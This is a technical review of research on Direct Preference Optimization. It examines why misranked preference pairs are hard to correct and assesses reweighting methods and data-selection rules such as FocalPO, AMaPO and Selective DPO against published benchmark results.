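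In the Pythia run described in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and the margins kept growing, mostly on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Across all three models, the pairs the trained policy ranked correctly tended to be those the reference model had ranked correctly.

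Their Theorem 4.1, the formula from the previous section, explains this pattern. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). This threshold is about 0.31 for the worked pair.

Together, the theorem and the gradient factor explain why large errors are hard to correct. When the ranking flips, the margin is βc, so the factor is σ(−βc). For the worked pair this is 0.27, about half its starting value. If c were 50, the factor would be 0.007, and the gradient would almost vanish before the policy ranked the pair correctly.

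When the reference model ranks a pair correctly, c is negative and the condition is easy to meet. With c at −10, the policy also ranks the pair correctly as long as its loss stays below 1.31, almost twice the starting value. The DPO loss on a pair can therefore rise during training while the policy still ranks it correctly.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one and trains the model to increase the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a fixed amount. If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that amount, the trained model ranks the pair wrongly even at zero loss.

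### What the stubborn pairs look like

Chen and colleagues' examples suggest a more ordinary explanation for some of these failures than that DPO fails to teach preferences. In the pair with the largest c they print, a user has been discussing VPN services and says they will check a review site. The rejected response is "You're welcome." The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing VPNs.

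Here c is 457.6, mainly because almost any specific long paragraph is far less probable than a two-word reply like "You're welcome." With β at 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10^(−20) before the ranking flipped. A model can learn to give detailed replies without ever making one specific paragraph more likely than that short reply.

During training, this pair's average loss was 3.05, far above its starting value of 0.693. A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a margin of roughly −3, where the factor is about 0.95, so the pair was getting almost the greatest weight that DPO can give. Yet the policy had moved towards the rejected response, as it had for the other two hard examples, whose losses were 2.2 and 0.95. A large factor does not guarantee that the model learns a pair, because updates from other pairs may push in the opposite direction.

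Some misrankings would remain even if training were perfect. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss when the data records the true share α of people who prefer the chosen response:

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [ π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

For the worked pair, the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability is e^(−10), and 1/β is 10. The ideal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability only if α / (1 − α) exceeds e, where α is the share of people who prefer that response. That share must be above about 73%, so if it is 65%, the ideal policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model produces this result by design.

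This limit explains only a small part of the low scores. Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, which has four human votes per pair, to calculate the ranking accuracy that ideal training would give for several values of β. Zephyr's median ideal accuracy was 99%, but its actual accuracy was 42%. Across the four models they compared, this gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points, counting both raw and length-normalized scores, and the smallest gap came from a length-normalized comparison.

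In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 3 models with DPO and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the two responses independently of their quality. Average accuracy was between 53% and 56%, in line with the 2024 findings, but it depended heavily on style. The models ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, and 13% to 19% when it had the worse style.

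However, the same four DPO models had ranking accuracies between 65% and 82% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs similar to the training data, so DPO does not always result in low ranking accuracy. These scores are hard to compare with those of Chen and colleagues, who used different data and, for UltraFeedback, a much stricter test.

The datasets in Chen and colleagues' study contain text that people or other models wrote, so their 2024 results may overstate how hard wrong rankings are to correct when developers generate their own pairs. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared UltraFeedback's original responses with new ones that the model being trained had generated for the same prompts. The reference model's log-probability gaps varied less for the new responses and were closer to zero on average. DPO should therefore correct wrong rankings of these responses more easily, because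 the errors are smaller.

### Ranking responses and writing them

Training on a pair the model already ranks correctly can still change what the model writes, which is what users see. Suppose a question has one-word answers, and the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 5%. If training raises the chosen answer to 40% and cuts the rejected one to 1%, ranking accuracy stays the same, but users get the better answer four times as often. With a β of 0.1, the margin after this change is only 0.3, so the pair keeps about 85% of its starting weight.

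Ranking accuracy can also improve while the model's writing gets worse. Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia 2.8B model for one epoch of DPO and measured its ranking accuracy and win rate at successive checkpoints. The win rate was how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to the reference model's on 500 training prompts. Both measures rose together early on, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate declined. The loss on test data was still falling, so the decline was not ordinary overfitting.

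In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's contribution to the loss by values from 0 to 2 and trained a model with each. With multipliers of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With smaller multipliers, which tie the model less closely to the reference model, the two measures did not always move together. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing margins too much damages abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. Both experiments used one small model and one dataset, so the point at which the two measures stop moving together may well differ for other models.

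*Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses a small calculation to show that a model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate even without noisy data or poor optimization. In the example, a starting model gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and badly misranks the pairs that involve the first. Of two hypothetical trained models, the one with the lower loss wins 54% of comparisons against the starting model, and the one with the higher loss wins 67%. This can happen because the loss depends on how well a model separates the responses in each pair rather than how often it produces each response, which affects the win rate.

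Checking whether a model already ranks a pair correctly is a poor way to tell whether the model can still learn from it, because DPO-trained chat models are seldom used to rank responses.

### Giving correct pairs more weight, or less

Liu and colleagues designed a loss called FocalPO that shifts weight from misranked pairs to correctly ranked ones. They reasoned that because DPO seldom corrects misranked pairs, training on them is wasted. This is the opposite of the shift that should help if correctly ranked pairs taught the model little.

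The idea reverses a method from computer vision. There, focal loss multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the right answer, so that easy examples count for less. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ instead, with p = σ(m) and γ = 0.05, so that misranked pairs count for less. Differentiating the new loss gives the factor that replaces σ(−m):

σ(−m) · σ(m)^γ · ( 1 + γ · log σ(m) )

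Liu and colleagues also tested a version that stresses misranked pairs, using the original (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1. The factors for all three losses, worked out from their formulas, are:

| Implicit margin | DPO | FocalPO | Version stressing misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

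FocalPO gives correctly ranked pairs almost the same weight as DPO does and gives misranked pairs less. No pair gets more weight than under DPO, so correctly ranked pairs gain weight only relative to misranked ones. With the γ that Liu and colleagues use, the weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, although they write that it is highest for margins close to zero. A misranked pair with a margin of −2 still gets six times the weight of a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 2.

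The FocalPO paper compares its method with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. Llama 3 Instruct was trained on pairs of its own responses, and Mistral was trained on UltraFeedback.

| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
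| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, SimPO | 47.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 21.4% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral 7B, FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

FocalPO beat DPO on every measure. The largest gain was 6.5 points in length-controlled win rate for Llama 3, while most of the others were under 2.5 points. The reweighting may not have caused these gains. Between margins of −0.5 and 0.5, FocalPO changes the relative weight of misranked and correct pairs by only about 5%, and with β at 0.01, even a margin of 0.5 requires a change of 50 in the log-probability ratio. Without repeated runs, the effect of such a small change is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

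FocalPO is also less closely connected to Chen and colleagues' findings than it appears. They used probabilities to decide which pairs were misranked, but FocalPO weights pairs by their implicit margin. When training starts, FocalPO gives every pair the same factor of 0.47, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly. It then gives less weight only to pairs that DPO moves in the wrong direction.

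The version that stresses misranked pairs did worse than ordinary DPO. This is evidence against the claim that correctly ranked pairs are dispensable, because that version removes about three-quarters of the usual weight of a correctly ranked pair at a margin of 2. However, it is not an even comparison between the two emphases, because FocalPO reduces the weight of a misranked pair at a margin of −2 by only a fifth. The two versions differ in how much they reduce weights as well as in which pairs they favor.

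Deng and colleagues recommend the opposite, arguing that DPO's gradients are too large for correctly ranked pairs and too small for misranked ones. Their method, AMaPO, builds on SimPO and compares each pair's length-normalized score with the average for its batch, the group of pairs in one training step. It gives pairs below the average a higher target, which increases their gradients, and sets the target to zero for the rest, which reduces theirs.

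AMaPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four models tested. On Llama 3 8B Base it scored 26.4%, against 18.2% for DPO and 22.0% for SimPO. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reducing the influence of pairs the model already ranks correctly, since AMaPO also differs from DPO in how it handles length and the reference model.

Deng and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the zero target for correctly ranked pairs and keeping the rest of the method. On Llama 3 8B Base, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, the best result in that comparison, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Playing down correct pairs with the zero target therefore helped the Base model but hurt the Instruct model on win rate, the more informative benchmark. The Instruct models trained on their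 own responses and the Base models on UltraFeedback's, so the difference may come from the data as much as from the models.

Independent comparisons give little reason to expect large gains from either kind of reweighting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, including FocalPO, using the same code and five seeds for each method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

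The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. One variant scored 4.1 points above DPO and still did not pass the corrected significance threshold. Li also discovered that a software fault had made training runs identical across seeds, and then repeated only five of the algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters. Rankings at that size may not hold for larger models, since SimPO was clearly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but scored higher at 7 billion.

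### Why a redundant pair may still be needed

Reweighting keeps every pair in the dataset, whereas selection removes some for good. This matters because a pair's margin depends on which other pairs the model has trained on. If 1,000 pairs all favour direct answers over evasive ones, a model trained on a few hundred of them will have large margins and small gradients on the rest. Dropping any one of the remaining pairs would then lose little. But if a developer scores every pair with a model trained on half the dataset, all 1,000 may look easy, and discarding every easy pair would leave none to teach the model to prefer direct answers.

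A pair that is easy now may become hard later. DPO recalculates the factor each time it processes a pair, so if updates from other data reduce the margin, the pair regains weight on the next pass, unless it has been discarded. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the policy came to misrank some pairs during training that the reference model had ranked correctly, which suggests that a model has to keep training on some pairs to keep ranking them correctly.

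## Keeping only the pairs with the smallest margins

A natural response to the case against easy pairs is to keep only the hard ones, as Qi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) propose. They train on the hardest tenth of pairs, and their models do slightly better than models trained on a random tenth. However, their arguments support choosing pairs with margins near zero, and their rule picks those with the most negative margins first.

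### The rule and the arguments for it

The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the implicit margin of every pair, using an aligned scoring model and its checkpoint from before preference training.
2. Sort the pairs from the lowest margin to the highest.
3. Keep the lowest 10%, or every pair below a fixed threshold, and train the target model on them.

One argument for the rule is based on the gradient factor σ(−m), which approaches 1 as the margin m becomes very negative. Qi and colleagues write that the factor peaks at one half when m is zero, although a limit in their own derivation shows otherwise. They set negative margins aside as undesirable, and among the remaining pairs, those with margins closest to zero do have the largest factor.

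The other argument is about information. If p = σ(m) is the implied probability that the label is right, the entropy of the preference is

H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is highest when p is one half, as for a fair coin, and falls towards zero as either outcome becomes certain. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model learns most from pairs to which the scoring model assigns a p of one half. Their formulas mistakenly multiply the margin by β a second time, which changes the size of these quantities but not the order of the pairs.

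| Implicit margin | Implied probability that the label is right | Entropy | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The procedure includes pairs with negative margins, which the derivation excludes. It ranks a pair with a margin of −4 ahead of a pair at 0, although the first pair's entropy is only about an eighth as high. The entropy argument supports sorting by distance from zero instead. The corrected gradient factor does support the procedure's order, but only because it favours the misranked pairs that Qi and colleagues call undesirable.

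The selected tenth may contain no pairs with margins near zero. If the scoring model gives more than 10% of a dataset negative margins, every selected pair will be one it misranks. This is likely, since even the best reward model in the paper gets 22% of RewardBench's comparisons wrong, and public preference data is noisier than RewardBench. Qi and colleagues describe the length of the selected pairs and their overlap with other methods' choices, but not how many have negative margins. They also don't compare sorting by signed margin with sorting by distance from zero, which would show whether misranked pairs or pairs with margins near zero are responsible for their results.

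### What the selected tenth does for DPO

Qi and colleagues tested the rule on four datasets: SHP, with 385,000 pairs based on human preferences, and three synthetic sets, Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, the last with 100,000 pairs. For the DPO experiments they trained Tulu 3 after its supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4o judged its answers on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rates were:

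| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

The lowest-margin tenth clearly beat the full dataset on Skywork, beat it by about a point on RLHFlow, and roughly tied with it on the other two datasets. A random tenth, which requires no scoring, did nearly as well. It produced 91% to 95% of the selected tenth's improvement over the model's win rate before DPO, which was 2.57%. On Skywork, it also beat the full dataset, by 1.5 points. Choosing pairs by margin instead of at random added 0.9 to 1.3 points to the win rate.

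Training on the selected tenth of UltraFeedback gives a raw win rate of 19.52%, against 16.82% for the full dataset, but this 2.7-point lead disappears after correcting for length. The model trained on the selected pairs probably wrote longer answers, which would fit the rule's tendency to pick pairs with long responses.

Qi and colleagues report one figure for each setting, with no error bars or repeated seeds. If each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 comparisons were a plain win or loss, a win rate of 18% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing two models on the same instructions removes some of that noise, but no single gap between selected and random pairs is convincing. The gaps are more convincing together, because the selected tenth of the pairs beat a random tenth in all four DPO comparisons and all five comparisons that used reward models. These results are not independent,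 since both tasks draw on the same selected pairs, but luck is unlikely to explain all nine.

The scoring model was not the model being trained, so these experiments test only indirectly whether difficulty for the model being trained matters. A direct test would be to score the pairs with a preference-trained copy of Tulu 3 and then train a fresh copy on the selected pairs.

### Reward models and the size of the subset

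For the reward models, Qi and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench. The revised paper adds a fifth dataset, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless preferences.

| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.706 | 0.688 | 0.701 |
| Skywork | 0.759 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.733 | 0.702 | 0.739 |
| RLHFlow | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 0.705 | 0.680 | 0.711 |

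Here the full dataset did better on every set except SHP. Qi and colleagues state that their subset surpasses the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in their main reward-model table it does so in only 11 of 20 comparisons (55%). These comparisons cover four categories and a total for each of four datasets.

Accuracy fell most on reasoning. On Skywork, the reward model trained on the full dataset scored 0.835 on reasoning, compared with 0.634 for the model trained on a random tenth and 0.614 for the one trained on the selected tenth. Selection also did worse than random sampling on reasoning for SHP and RLHFlow, and about the same for UltraFeedback. Its gains over random sampling came from the chat and safety categories, so a developer who cares about mathematics or code has little reason to adopt it.

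Qi and colleagues also varied the share of SHP that they kept:

| Share kept | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.628 |
| 10% | 0.706 |
| 15% | 0.711 |
| 20% | 0.708 |
| 30% | 0.698 |
| 50% | 0.699 |
| 100% | 0.701 |

They consider 10–15% the best range. From 10% upwards, though, all the results lie within 1.3 percentage points of one another, so the peak at 15% could easily be noise. The drop at 5% is much larger, and a shortage of data does not obviously explain it. Five per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, whereas a reward model trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback, only about 6,100 pairs, scored 0.733.

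A more likely explanation is that the pairs with the very lowest margins, which the rule ranks highest, are poor training data, and that the next 5% make up for them. Training on a random 5% of SHP would test this by separating the effect of the selection from the effect of the subset's smaller size.

Qi and colleagues also compare their rule with Selective DPO, but their description only partly matches the method Gao and colleagues proposed. Gao and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest held-out loss and train on them from easy to hard. The reason they give for this selection is the model's limited capacity. Qi and colleagues correctly say that the method favours pairs with a large policy margin, but they also say that it favours low reward-model uncertainty, which it does not use, and that its purpose is to avoid unstable gradients.

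The comparison also kept only 10% of each dataset, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback. The baseline's length-controlled win rate matched that of random selection on SHP and was lower on the other three datasets. If the implementation did favour large margins, these results suggest that the easiest tenth of a dataset makes a poor training set, but they provide little evidence about Selective DPO as its developers use it.

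### Choosing pairs before anyone has labelled them

The entropy argument is better suited to a different problem, active preference learning, in which a developer has unlabelled pairs of responses and can afford to label only some of them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labelling near-ties in this setting because they are the most ambiguous pairs, so their labels are informative.

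The entropy H(p) of the model's prediction measures how much the developer can expect to learn from a label. Before the label arrives, the model gives one response a probability p of being preferred and the other 1 − p. Its loss will be −log p if the label favors the first response and −log(1 − p) if it favors the second. The average of these losses, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is H(p). If those probabilities are accurate, a 50/50 pair therefore has the highest expected loss.

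Once the label is known, the actual loss can be computed instead of the expected loss, which is the entropy. At a margin of −2, the entropy is 0.37 but the actual loss is 2.13, because the model gave the label a low probability. The high loss may mean that the model has something to learn from the pair, or that the label is wrong.

This difference also changes which errors enter the training data. Suppose a model prefers the better response in 1,000 pairs, always by a margin of 2, and 50 of the labels are reversed. Measured against the labels, 950 pairs have a margin of 2 and 50 have a margin of −2. A rule that selects pairs in order from the lowest margin will pick all 50 mislabelled pairs before any correctly labelled one. A developer who chooses before labelling cannot tell the two groups apart, so about 5% of the chosen pairs will be mislabelled.

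Another difference is that active learning saves the cost of labels, which may require an expert's time, whereas discarding pairs that are already labelled saves only computation.

### Active selection in DPO experiments

The best-known active method for DPO chooses pairs on which the model is confident, rather than uncertain. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) generate two responses to each of a few thousand prompts and calculate the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. They send the 128 pairs with the largest absolute difference to GPT-4 for labelling, retrain the model from its original weights on all the labels collected so far, and repeat. They hope to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, since those produce large gradients.

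*CoAct* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty. That is the reverse of the original rule, so results for this baseline in later papers may not come from the same method.

The gradient argument for large differences has a weakness. Let a be the absolute margin and e the chance that the model has ranked the pair wrongly. The expected gradient factor is then

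e · σ(a) + (1 − e) · σ(−a)

This exceeds one half, the factor for a near-tie, only if a confident model is wrong more often than right (e above one half), because σ(a) and σ(−a) add up to 1. The factor is only part of the gradient, so large-margin pairs could still produce larger updates if their responses differ more.

Muldrew and colleagues nevertheless found gains. They used two small models of the time, a GPT-2 model that completed film reviews and a Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. Each had about 0.8 billion parameters, and every run was repeated with nine seeds. With 256 labels, their method gave the film-review model an 82% win rate against its starting version, compared with 76% for random selection. With 768 labels, the lead had shrunk to two points. The summarization model's win rate against human-written summaries was 60% with 512 labels, compared with 56% for random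 selection. The first batch of 128 labels made no clear difference, as expected when every margin is still zero.

In later tests, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025, *ActiveDPO*) found that the method did well with Gemma 2B but worse than random selection with Llama 2 7B. They suggest that large margins often expose errors early in training, but that as the implicit reward improves, selecting for large margins increasingly picks pairs the model already ranks correctly.

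Their alternative selects pairs whose gradients point in directions that the pairs already chosen do not cover, whatever the size of their margins. It produced responses with higher average rewards than the other methods did, though the same reward model labeled the pairs and scored the responses. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two datasets and trained both versions on the same three sets of preference pairs. One set produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other, which suggests that it is risky to choose data with a model other than the one being trained.

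*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' method on four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using three seeds. This version first picks prompts with high entropy, then pairs with large margins. It had no consistent advantage over random selection in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection scored higher on all three models tested (85% to 66% on Qwen3 1.7B).

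Active selection sometimes protected a model from collapse. When Gemma 2B trained on labels from one safety reward model, random selection lowered its scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with very large differences between seeds, while active selection did not lower them.

Choosing the most uncertain pairs has done worse still for DPO. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 open models to the prompts in UltraFeedback and used an ensemble of reward models to predict the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction. Different rules then chose one pair per prompt for labelling. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same Tulu 3 8B model that Qi and colleagues used, with these gains over the untrained model in percentage points:

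| How the pair was chosen | Average of four benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 7.7 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 28.1 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that differences of at least 0.8 points on the four-benchmark average and 2 points on RewardBench 2 are meaningful. By that standard, uncertain pairs were clearly worse than random ones for DPO and about as good for reward models. Pairs with a large expected gap in quality were far better for DPO. The researchers suggest that ambiguous comparisons between similarly good answers give a noisier signal.

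These results do not directly contradict Qi and colleagues', because the selection rules use different quantities. InfoMax selects pairs whose preference the ensemble cannot estimate precisely. A near-tie may not qualify, since the ensemble can estimate with high confidence that two responses are equally good. DeltaUCB uses a predicted external gap rather than an implicit margin. These rules also choose among 30 responses to each prompt, so they change which answers the model learns from, whereas Qi and colleagues' method can only keep or drop existing pairs.

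Active selection may matter more when labels are very scarce. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses optimal experimental design, a statistical method for planning informative measurements, to choose 175 comparisons for DPO from a pool of 1,000 film-review prompts. Training on these comparisons gave a better trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model than training on the benchmark selection. Qi and colleagues' smallest subset has about 6,100 pairs, 35 times as many, so even a random subset of that size would probably cover most of what a model could learn from the full dataset.

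## Discarding the pairs with the highest loss

Selective DPO, which Gao and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, drops the pairs with the lowest margins and trains on the rest. Gao and colleagues report that this more than doubled one model's win rate. Qi and colleagues do the opposite, training on the low-margin pairs, and report that these subsets beat the full dataset in 88% of DPO comparisons.

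### How Selective DPO works

The method has three steps:

1. Train six scoring models on random halves of the dataset and average each pair's three held-out losses.
2. Rank the pairs by this average and keep a fixed share from the easy end. For UltraFeedback-binarized the share is 50%, or about 30,500 pairs.
3. Train a fresh copy of the fine-tuned model on the kept pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, making one pass from the easiest pair to the hardest.

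The last step is unusual, because developers normally shuffle training data. Training on easy examples first is known as curriculum learning.

Gao and colleagues base the method on three claims: pairs differ consistently in difficulty, the hardest pairs make the trained model worse, and larger models can handle harder pairs. Different models learn the same pairs in a consistent order, which supports the first claim. The other two depend on what happens when a model trains on the hard pairs.

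### What happens when training reaches the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues took four fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and two datasets. One was UltraFeedback-binarized. The other was Argilla's dpo-mix-7k, a smaller collection with a reputation for higher quality. They trained each model on each dataset in three ways:

- on all the pairs in random order, as in standard DPO
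- on all the pairs, sorted from easy to hard
- on only the easiest 50% (UltraFeedback) or 60% (Argilla), in random order.

They ran each version with three seeds and tracked the win rate on AlpacaEval 2's instructions during training, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge. On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easier pairs. In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues report that the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% when training on UltraFeedback.

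The shuffled easy subset did about as well as the same pairs in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for the random-order runs and reused it for the other two, so this choice did not put standard DPO at a disadvantage.

However, a model that trains on half the pairs also makes half as many updates. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's win rate can decline as training moves its weights further from their initial values, so stopping earlier might help regardless of which pairs the developer drops. The random-order run gives a rough check, because at its midpoint the model has trained on a random half of the data. A separate run on a random half would have been a cleaner control.

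Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations for the decline by training Mistral 7B on the Argilla pairs. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither removed the decline nor delayed it. To test whether the model forgets what it learned from the easy pairs once the pairs get harder, they filled part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs, so that the model saw easy and hard pairs throughout training. This worked no better than strict sorting. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help either.

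These tests used the dataset with the smaller drop. UltraFeedback has more faulty labels, so tests that rule out an explanation on a clean dataset may not rule it out on UltraFeedback.

The definition of held-out loss suggests another mechanism. If a pair's held-out loss is above 0.693, training on other pairs has lowered its margin. For small, plain gradient steps the effect is mutual, because the change that training on one pair makes to another's margin depends on the product of their gradients, whichever of the two is trained on. Training on such a pair will therefore tend to lower the margins of pairs the model has already learned, whether the pair has a wrong label, records a minority taste or is too complicated for the model.

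### Whether larger models can use harder pairs

Gao and colleagues favour the last explanation, that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. If so, a larger model should benefit from a larger share of the dataset. They tested this with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the Argilla pairs, with ten runs for each size. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard, measured the win rate at different shares of the data, fitted a parabola to the measurements and took its peak as the best share.

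| Model | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.3% |

Some of the pairs fit this account. When Gao and colleagues ranked the Argilla pairs for Mistral 7B, the three easiest all had a plain, correct chosen response and a rejected response written in the voice of an excitable, giggling character. Almost any chat model could learn that distinction. The examples from about 60% of the way up the ranking, near where performance began to fall, had correct labels but required more skill. One involved adding two large numbers, and another involved translating Japanese into Filipino.

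The increase with model size is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from three sizes of one model family on one small dataset. A parabola is also symmetrical, so the position of its fitted peak depends partly on how steeply the win rate rises at the start. If the 14B model improved more slowly over the first pairs, its fitted peak could move to the right even if the decline began at the same point.

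The best share of pairs to keep also seems to vary between datasets. Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback for their 7B models, whereas the fitted optimum for Qwen 2.5 7B on the Argilla pairs was 71%. That difference is larger than the one between the optima for the 3B and 14B models, so a developer cannot choose the share from the model's size alone.

### The benchmark results

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated with the benchmarks' usual GPT-4 judges. The strongest competing method was WPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to produce.

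| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 20.8% | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, WPO | 23.7% | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 20.3% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, WPO | 22.2% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
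| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Selective DPO improved on DPO by 12 points in length-controlled win rate on Mistral and by 6.7 points on Llama 3. These gains are far larger than the roughly one point that Qi and colleagues gained over random selection, and too large to attribute to sampling noise on 805 instructions. The lead over WPO is much smaller, at 2.7 and 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate and at most one point on Arena-Hard.

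Gao and colleagues took most of the baseline results, including those for DPO, from the paper that introduced SimPO. Differences in training set-up could therefore explain part of the gap, especially since they tried five learning rates for Selective DPO on each model. But the borrowed figures are probably about right. Their paper also reports results for two variants of DPO designed for noisy labels, which the SimPO paper did not cover, and both scored within a point of the borrowed DPO results on AlpacaEval 2.

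Length is a more serious concern. Correcting for length raises DPO's win rate on both models but lowers Selective DPO's, which suggests that removing the hard pairs led to longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and say it may come from a bias in the data. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Selective DPO clearly beat SimPO and WPO in raw win rate, but its length-controlled win rate was only comparable to theirs.

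The way the share of pairs to keep was chosen also biases these results upward. Gao and colleagues chose 50% based on an earlier experiment that used the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 instructions as the final test, though with a different judge. They also suggest that other developers tune the share on AlpacaEval 2. The choice matters because keeping too few or too many pairs hurt performance. Arena-Hard is a better check because it wasn't used to set the share. Selective DPO still beat the borrowed DPO results on that benchmark by 6.6 and 8.2 points, although those win rates aren't corrected for length.

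Discarding hard pairs can also weaken a model's skills. On the GSM8K math problems, every model scored lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. The difference was under one point for Gemma and about six for Llama 3. Mistral fell from 40.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for Mistral's result. Mathematical pairs tend to be hard, so the filter removes many of them. The model also often reached the right answer but wrote it in a conversational style that didn't match the benchmark's answer format. When the researchers kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. A cutoff that suits a chat benchmark may therefore be wrong for mathematics, and a developer who checks only AlpacaEval 2 would not notice.

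### Reruns and borrowed versions

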